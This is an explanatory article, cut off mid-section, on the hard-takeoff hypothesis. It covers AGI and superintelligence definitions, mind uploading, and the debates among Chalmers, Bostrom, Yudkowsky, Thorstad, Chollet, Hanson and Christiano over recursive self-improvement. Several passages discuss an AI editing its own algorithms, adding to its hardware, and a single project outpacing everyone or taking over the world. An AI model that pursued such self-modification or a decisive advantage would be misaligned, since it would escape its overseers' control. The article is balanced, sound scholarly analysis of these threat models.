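# Hard takeoff and the timescale for AGI and mind uploading: the arguments for and against

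## What are a hard takeoff, AGI and mind uploading?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, days or months. People who expect one argue mainly that building AI is itself intellectual work, so an AI that did it well could help to build a better AI, which would be more help with the next one, and so on. The idea dates from the 1960s and for decades interested mostly mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers, but companies that build AI now write about it in their plans.

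Mind uploading is the idea of simulating a particular person's brain on a computer in enough detail that the person's mind continues there. It appears in much of the same literature, partly because the same futurists predicted both and partly because a very capable AI might do the science that uploading requires.

When AI will reach human level is a separate question from how fast it will improve afterwards. Someone could expect human-level AI in fifty years and think it would surpass every living scientist within a week, or expect it next year and think it would then improve slowly for a long time.

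### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do about all the cognitive work that people can do. There are many other definitions, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. The founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", without specifying which tasks count or how many of them make "most". In surveys, AI researchers are often asked about machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. A stricter version compares the machine with the best professionals. One research group used a model of human abilities from psychology to split intelligence into ten domains and scored AI systems against a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4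 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57 percent, with long-term memory a serious gap. The term "transformative AI" is defined by consequences rather than ability, and means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

OpenAI has used the term AGI in two ways. *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses it for systems "generally smarter than humans", which is a more demanding definition than the one in the company's charter.

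Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes the economy. The gaps can be long. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors, although ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

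Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best human experts in practically every field. The forecasters Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, define it more strictly, as AI that is "much better" than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

### How AI can help to build AI

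A modern AI model is a large neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically. The developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, code and other material, and a procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network predicts the material better. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a test, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

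How good a model is depends on compute, algorithms, data and experiments. Compute is the amount of computation available for training a model, running it or testing research ideas. Algorithms are the design of the network and the training procedure. A better algorithm reaches the same ability with less compute, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Data is what the model learns from, including practice problems that people or other models write for it. Experiments show which changes help. Researchers seldom know this beforehand, so they train many small models, compare them, and spend large sums only on the changes that did well.

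"AI improving AI" therefore covers fairly ordinary jobs. A model can write the software that runs the training, suggest a new algorithm, write practice problems, run an experiment and interpret the outcome, or help engineers design chips. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes AI doing a rising share of the work of creating a new AI. Perhaps a coding assistant does 1 percent, a later system does 5 or 50 percent, and an AGI, by definition, could do all of it. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The phrase refers to work of this kind, but it is a company's description of its own product and gives no percentage.

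Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. It becomes an intelligence explosion if it is strong enough to keep progress speeding up. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, take up the distinction between changing oneself, getting better at tasks, and getting better at self-improvement. A computer virus that rewrites its own code changes itself without getting any better. A system can also get better at its tasks while its method of improvement stays fixed, but then the gains shrink. Only a system that gets better at improving itself has the feedback that an intelligence explosion requires.

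Zhang and colleagues also sort self-improving systems by the part that changes: the instructions a model works from, its store of notes and tools, its weights, or the program code around it. A model can rewrite its instructions in seconds, but training a large successor from scratch usually takes weeks or months on many chips. So the popular picture of a program editing its own source code overnight fits some of these changes much better than others.

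### What "fast" can mean

The glossary of LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate took place, defines a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades and a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition but moderate by Bostrom's. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, notes in its textbook that many writers use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "foom" (a word imitating the sound of a rocket-like ascent) interchangeably.

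Estimates of takeoff speed depend on the starting point used. The researcher Tom Davidson published a model of takeoff in 2023 and summarized it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do 100 percent. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 50 percent chance that this would take under three years and 25 percent that it would take under one. For going from 20 to 100 percent of the tasks in AI research, the chances were about 30 percent and 10 percent. Davidson expected AI to take over AI research sooner than the rest of the economy, so research would already be moving quickly by the time AI could do 20 percent of tasks economy-wide.

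Takeoffs differ in more than length. A takeoff can be discontinuous, meaning that capability jumps well above its previous trend, and it can be local, meaning that one project pulls far ahead of everybody else. In the classic hard-takeoff story, the takeoff is short, discontinuous and local. *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes, recounts this story, in which a small team with little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was the story's best-known advocate.

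A change can be smooth and still very quick, though. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) opens with the example of Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI no longer expects a single dramatic breakthrough and sees AGI as the outcome of steady increments. But the company's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also warned that a transition that starts slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages".

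*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that compares the main positions, lists other combinations of views. It describes Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, as expecting no sudden jump but thinking that one project could still turn a small lead into a decisive one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and the leading defender of a slow takeoff, expects neither a jump nor a single winner, but he still thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. People who predict a "slow takeoff" seldom deny that AI will far surpass humans.

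Christiano also proposed using economic growth to tell the two apart. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first. At 3 percent annual growth, roughly its present pace, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 percent. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in history. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

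Anyone could check the test afterwards, but it measures AI only indirectly, through output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI can replace human workers completely and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output then comes when AI output goes from equaling human output to three times as much. Leaving aside growth in human output, total output would rise by roughly 2, 7, 20, 50 and then 100 percent in successive years. With a little ordinary growth added, output doubles over the first four of those years, so the takeoff barely counts as slow, though people living through it might not call it that. Conversely, the test could classify gradual progress in AI as a fast takeoff. If AI improved steadily for years inside a few laboratories but businesses were slow to adopt it, output could stay near its old path until superintelligence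 arrived and then double within a year.

### Emulating a brain

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Making one would require scanning the brain, turning the scan into a working model and running it. Mind uploading means using such a model to continue a person's mind. Even if an emulation talked, remembered and decided just as the original person did, people could still disagree about whether that person had survived.

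Today's AI models are not emulations, because their makers did not copy anyone's brain or need a full account of how brains work. An emulation would still be a form of human-level machine intelligence, and LessWrong's glossary lists emulation as one way a soft takeoff could happen.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought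 it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, and that its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from people joined so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman, or from biological improvements to the brain. Whichever came first, Vinge expected a runaway, and he described the world as already "Post-Human" a month or two, or even a day or two, afterwards. He also acknowledged that the runaway might never come if single neurons computed far more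 than most people believed, since the hardware of 1992 could then be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power.

Vinge called the event the singularity, a word that has caused some confusion. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often because it goes to infinity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains. Vinge meant a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. His use doesn't require anything to become infinite, and neither does the earlier one he credited to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of ever-accelerating technology rather than superhuman minds.

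The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word "Singularity" famous with a book in 2005. He predicts that AI will be able to do everything a human can in 2029, and that the Singularity will come in 2045, when people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He expected the technology for uploading a brain by about 2040. In 2024 he told the radio program Science Friday that he was keeping to 2045, and that AI would probably reach the human level before 2029.

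### Arrival date against speed

*Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes a passage in which OpenAI's chief executive wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. Altman called this a "two-by-two matrix". People have held views in all four parts of it, if the time to AGI is measured from the year each person spoke.

| | Fast afterwards | Gradual afterwards |
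|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario: from superhuman programmer to superintelligence within months, in 2027 | Kurzweil in 2024: human-level AI by 2029, the Singularity in 2045 |
| **AGI late** | Vinge in 1993: superhuman intelligence 12 to 37 years away, then a runaway in days or months | AI researchers in a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite: machines better at every task by 2047, all labor automated by 2116 (medians) |

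Some of these fit their places only loosely. Kurzweil's sixteen years end with the merging of people and machines, and AI could overtake the best experts well before that. The survey's 69 years are for AI to spread through the economy, and part of the gap comes from how the researchers worded the two questions. *AI 2027* was a scenario, and its authors attached wide uncertainty to it. One of them, Kokotajlo, later estimated that programming would be fully automated in late 2029, then moved the estimate to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its forecasts slightly again.

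Of the combinations in the matrix, Altman preferred an early AGI with a slow takeoff, which he wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest. He argued that the two might go together because an early AGI would arrive with less of a "compute overhang", a stock of spare computing power that a new AI could exploit all at once. By this argument, a late AGI would have more chips available and could take off faster.

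Under Christiano's economic test, however, an earlier takeoff leaves less time for weaker AI to transform the economy first. If world output first doubled within a single year in 2031, the takeoff would count as slow only if a four-year doubling had begun by 2027, with growth averaging 19 percent a year over those four years.

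## Why would a machine that improves itself run away?

Good claimed in one sentence that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke that step into separate premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

### Chalmers's three premises

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
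2. If there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be AI that exceeds the smartest human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

Chalmers calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no war, shortage, ban or lack of interest stops people or machines from building what they are able to build. The resulting machine would be far above the minimum for superintelligence. But a person could accept all three premises and still expect a soft takeoff, because Chalmers lets "soon" mean within decades. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the last step.

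Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it, and that a simulation that behaved like the brain would count as AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan should produce it much faster. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman object that even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who asks about it lives on a planet where it did, so its appearance on Earth is weak evidence about how hard it is to produce. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers responded to this objection by resting the premise mainly on brain simulation.

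The extension premise depends on how people first build human-level AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can adjust it to produce geniuses, and simulating a brain more accurately would not make the simulated brain cleverer. But engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer, and Chalmers expects some such method to be available. He would be wrong if human intelligence were at or near a natural limit, which he considers unlikely.

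The argument depends mostly on the amplification premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports the thesis only briefly, suggesting that the gap in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but enough that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it conflates intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been as intelligent without being able to design a computer. Turing's machines also could not design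 anything themselves, so the example is no evidence about the next generation. The thesis could still be true, but the Turing case gives it almost no support.

Chalmers shows that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Programming ability would be enough, if better programs could write still better programs and if other useful abilities, such as scientific reasoning, improved along with it.

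### When gains compound and when they stop

If each generation of AI designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, capability grows without limit. It reaches 2.6 times its starting level after ten generations, 117 times after fifty and nearly 14,000 times after a hundred.

Now suppose that each gain is half the one before: 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Chalmers himself uses this example to show how the proportionality thesis might fail. Multiplying 1.10 by 1.05 by 1.025 and continuing forever gives about 1.21, so the AI improves at every step but never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting level. It gains almost 20 percent in the first four generations, and all the later generations together add less than two percentage points.

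Other patterns fall between these. If the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, capability levels off at about 2.65 times its starting level. If instead the second gain is half the first, the third is a third of the first, and so on, capability has no ceiling but takes about 620 generations to double. Good's "unquestionably" therefore does not follow from self-improvement alone, but also requires a claim about how quickly the gains shrink, if they shrink.

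The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that the gains from one generation of machines to the next might shrink. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That definition rules out shrinking gains, but the dispute then becomes whether each machine can really build such a successor, and Chalmers agreed that the prospects for an explosion may depend largely on this. He also repeated a teacher's parody of the argument. If someone trained a "superteacher" better than every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but it is unconvincing because a teacher who is 10 percent better probably does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and because the pupils' brains have limits.

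The speed of a takeoff also depends on how long each generation takes. At 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations, which is 49 years if each generation takes a year and less than one year if each takes a week. Chalmers describes an extreme case in which the generations get shorter. If computers double in speed for every two years of their designers' work, and the designers are AIs running on those computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so that infinitely many fit into four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, but the physical limits may be far above human speed. A hard takeoff requires the gains to continue for enough generations, and those generations to be short enough to fit into months.

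### Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the pace of improvement into a fraction, which Thorstad sets out:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the AI, weighted by the effort's quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the AI's intelligence by one unit. An AI that works on its own design contributes more effort as it improves. If total effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. That growth could still be slow, since at 2 percent a year a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.

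Bostrom gets an explosion by also assuming that doubling an AI's intelligence halves the difficulty of adding the next unit. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months, a mathematical singularity. These figures fit a starting point where the AI contributes as much design effort as its human developers.

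Bostrom's evidence that the difficulty falls is the record of computing. If AI systems doubled in capability about every 18 months while people applied roughly constant effort, the same effort produced larger and larger gains, so each unit must have become easier to add. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, because the research needed to keep chips improving at their usual rate rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. But chips that double in capacity every two years improve about three-millionfold over that period, so the effort per unit of capacity still fell enormously, and Bostrom's curve would remain explosive. Thorstad's other objection is stronger, because doubling a chip's capacity does not double an AI's intelligence. The history of chips is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to add intelligence.

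Bostrom has other reasons to expect improvement to be easy. Engineers might quickly streamline the first brain emulation, feed an AI a library's worth of knowledge, or run it on more hardware. Ordinary AI might be a single insight away from superintelligence, or an AI's general reasoning might become good enough for it to take over its own improvement. Thorstad finds the first three plausible, but sees no reason why such gains would continue for long. He regards the other two as restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen. They do describe how one could happen, but Bostrom gives no evidence of how likely they are.

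### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

Yudkowsky (2013) tried to supply some evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking an AI can do if it uses its thinking to get more computing power or better algorithms.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he does not claim that minds behave like uranium. Each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others, and the reaction grew once each neutron led on average to more than one new neutron. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

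If the return for AI is below one, improvement gradually stops, and a million copies of a genius achieve little more than a single genius would. If it is slightly above one, growth might resemble that of the world economy, a view Yudkowsky associates with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expects a return well above one. He expects much of it to come from better software and rented computers, so the AI would not have to wait for new chip factories.

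Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection improved brains by blind trial and error, and it worked in much the same way throughout the history of mammals. If each advance in intelligence had been far harder than the one before, the later advances should have taken far longer. But the path from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the path from there to modern humans took about 1.8 million. Yudkowsky admits that these species are only convenient markers and do not measure intelligence. Traces such as tools and campfires also seem to him to show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

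Yudkowsky then replaces natural selection with the AI itself. Evolution progressed steadily because natural selection applied fairly constant pressure from outside. A self-improving AI would use its own intelligence to make improvements, so its progress would accelerate as it became more intelligent. An AI too weak to find worthwhile improvements would get stuck. Yudkowsky expects few cases between these two outcomes.

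His second argument is about brain size. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed the brain to do the same thinking with fewer cells. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, selection would have favored a smaller brain that used less energy. Brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more useful. And since they grew only fourfold, higher intelligence does not seem to need exponentially more hardware at each step.

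This is weak support for a claim about machines far above human level. It comes from a single lineage and stops at humans, while the amplification premise is about what happens beyond them. Yudkowsky concedes that the returns can't be calculated from brain size, and that evolution, human engineers and AI almost certainly face different curves of difficulty. Language may also account for part of the human advantage over chimpanzees, because it let knowledge build up over generations, and a species can acquire language only once. Yudkowsky answers that humans may have gained only a small part of the possible benefits of communication. People still cannot copy a skill from one head to another, and the printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing.

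He has stronger grounds for thinking that there is room above the human level. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, even though the brain has an enormous number of working parts. Evolution shaped it for other tasks, and it would be a strange coincidence if it were close to the best possible design for computer science. Digital minds would have further advantages:

- **Speed.** A brain can carry out at most about a hundred steps in sequence each second. Ordinary processors manage billions.
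- **Copying.** Each new scientist needs decades of upbringing and education, but a trained AI can be running on another computer as soon as someone copies the file. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat an online team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the players could share their skill only through talk. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example.
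- **Self-editing.** People have used the profits of farming, science and computing to improve almost everything except the basic design of their own brains. An AI could change its own algorithms and add to its own hardware.

Speed and copying increase the effort in Bostrom's fraction, but they do not make the next improvement easier to find. They could still matter a lot even if intelligence stopped rising. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks its advantage over people would be at least as large as a human's over a dog.

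### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI will approach human intelligence, so he objects to the amplification premise, and especially to the assumption that fast growth will last.

Thorstad begins by arguing that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence. Many things grow explosively for a while and then slow down. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of argument by pointing out that people choose different comparisons and consider their own choice obvious. Kurzweil compares the singularity to the steady progress of computer chips, while others compare it to failed prophecies of a new world. Thorstad is right that a few suggestive facts cannot justify confidence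 in an explosion, but his demand for evidence does not by itself show where growth would stop.

Thorstad's next objection, that good ideas become harder to find, directly challenges the proportionality thesis. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and economists have measured falling returns to research in several fields, including chip design. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to invent better methods and so reach ideas that their predecessors could not. Thorstad answers that easy ideas would still run short whoever did the research. That is true, but how much researchers discover also depends on their ability. The shortage stops an explosion only if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the researchers improve.

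Thorstad's third objection is that bottlenecks would slow the process, which mainly challenges the word "soon" in the premise. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest could not speed up at all, the whole would be only ten times faster. That would still turn a decade of research into a year, but more intelligence could not raise the limit.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated a bottleneck of this kind using a researcher that chooses hypotheses to test. The researcher's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random, and every test takes a fixed time. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 can speed up discovery at most ninefold, and the simulated speedups ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. Even a researcher that always chose correctly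 needed 902 units of time when a test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when a test took one. The limit on the speedup follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence can neither shorten a test nor make it unnecessary. Luuk also accepts that bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

Thorstad's fourth objection is that physical limits restrict how many rounds of improvement are possible. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Defenders of the argument agree that growth must end somewhere. But Chalmers sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the limit, so physical limits would do more to cap an explosion than to prevent one. Thorstad adds that growth would probably slow while engineers looked for ways around each obstacle.

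His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. This undermines any version of the premise in which an AI becomes smarter mainly by acquiring hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

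Whether progress is linear depends on the scale, however. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had noticed that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. For a takeoff, the useful measure is how much sooner a better AI can produce the next one, and neither chess ratings nor transistor counts show that.

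Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than a hard takeoff requires, namely that growth will continue until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Chalmers's argument requires proportional gains only until AI reaches superintelligence. If AI could surpass the best human experts after a modest number of improvements, returns could decline afterwards without preventing the takeoff.

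### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, rejects the premise that a machine could increase its intelligence by working on itself in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, that most human intelligence is stored in civilization, and that the environment is what currently limits it. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes a related distinction between an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of technology.

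Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that nearly all of those problems are pure noise, while the real world has patterns.

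He gives the example of predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of another head as (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, the estimated chance of tails is one in six. Someone who already knew that the coin landed heads 73 percent of the time would predict slightly better at first, but the rule would be nearly as accurate within a few hundred flips, and it would work equally well for a coin that landed heads 7 percent of the time. The rule is therefore more general than a fixed guess of 73 percent, and a person who can also notice repeating sequences is more general still. Generality comes in degrees, and the theorem does not imply that humans have the most.

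Chollet also argued that children who grow up without human company never develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky's explanation is that human children have nearly always grown up among people, so evolution had no reason to build in what the surroundings reliably provided, but an engineer could. He points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached a far superhuman level at the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Go is an easy case, though, because its rules are complete, every game has a clear winner, and the program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Chollet's point about surroundings is stronger for subjects such as biology, where researchers have to wait for experiments.

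Chollet's other main argument concerns science, which already improves its own tools and methods. Each generation of scientists has better instruments, more knowledge and far more colleagues than the one before, but progress has stayed roughly steady. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to advance at the same linear pace.

Yudkowsky had accepted much of this observation four years earlier. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he wrote that science "scales ludicrously poorly" as the number of scientists grows, but he mostly blamed human institutions. Scientists spend years learning what their teachers already know, old theories often survive until their supporters retire, and funding and attention go to a few leaders. An AI that could copy its skills and share its thoughts directly would avoid many of these obstacles. He said this sociology was outside his field,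 and he gave two other explanations that would count against his view. Scientific problems may be getting harder as fast as science adds researchers, or each discovery may have to wait for the one before it. In either case, a million more copies of an AI would help about as little as a million more scientists, and an explosion would have to come from AIs that thought faster or better.

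## Would the change be sudden and local, or gradual and widespread?

AI progress could speed up enormously without a sudden jump in capability and without one company pulling far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky debated both possibilities with Hanson in 2008 and with Christiano in 2021. Neither opponent denied that growth could become much faster than it is now, but they disagreed with Yudkowsky about what would happen before that and how many people would take part in it.

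### One project or a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts on this question and a transcript of their 2011 live debate. Yudkowsky thought a single project might find the key insight behind a self-improving AI, and that the AI would then improve too quickly for anyone else to catch up. Hanson expected many small innovations, which people would trade and copy across the whole economy.

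Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools do sometimes improve each other rapidly, but the process usually soon stops. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

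The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its inventions had not made it radically more productive, even at inventing. He attributed this to the fact that an effective tool needs a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

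Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because too little of his team's work improved the team's own abilities, whereas an AI that could edit itself would use its work to improve itself. Hanson replied that being able to change one's own design is different from knowing which changes would help.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how large a lead the best competitor gains. The lead tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small if competitors can learn from each other's work, share standards or need each other's products. He argued that farming and industry spread fairly evenly mainly because information had become much harder to keep secret. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself, which he considered one of the most important factors.

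Hanson and Yudkowsky also read history differently. Hanson pointed out that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had each raised growth rates by a similar factor, and he used this pattern to estimate the size of the next acceleration. Yudkowsky took the estimate to mean an economy that doubled every month, or grew about 4,000-fold in a year, and thought even this too slow for a self-improving AI. He argued that the largest accelerations came from changes to the process of improvement, such as writing and science. Hanson objected that writing appeared at about the same time as farming but did little to help farmers, and that scientific thinking had arisen many times without causing an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky answered that he was describing how fast knowledge improves, which population and output figures measure poorly. This answer protects his theory from Hanson's counterexamples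 but leaves little historical evidence to support it.

### Do weaker versions come first?

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* restated the gradual view without relying on Hanson's expectation that the first human-level AIs would be emulated brains. Its main argument is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before they can build the best one. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be very powerful, so it would already have begun to transform the economy. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier half as much would probably have been enough to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. The enormous profits from that earlier AI would have given investors a strong reason to build it.

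Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it. *Takeoff speeds* still predicts that the process will lead to "runaway growth", in a passage that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes. Christiano expects an intelligence explosion and denies only that it would begin with a jump.

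He explained why in a long online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Suppose that AI's contribution to AI research grows steadily until it equals the human contribution. At that point, AI is by definition about as fast as the human researchers, so its next doubling in usefulness should take something like a year. It should therefore overtake them before it can double its abilities in ten seconds. After that, Christiano said, AI might make the whole field twice as fast, then twice as fast again after another six months, and again after three. If the intervals kept shrinking, as in Chalmers's example of computers that speed up their own designers, a takeoff that started gradually could still end very fast.

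Christiano also described a case in which he would expect a hard takeoff. If people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started doing so, the accumulated gains could arrive all at once.

### Thresholds, chimpanzees and regulators

Yudkowsky agreed that every invention has precursors, but he denied that the precursors have to be useful. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of uranium and graphite that could not quite sustain one. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not just slightly slower airplanes. No one launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI with 95 percent of the necessary technology might likewise have far less than 10 percent of the effect.

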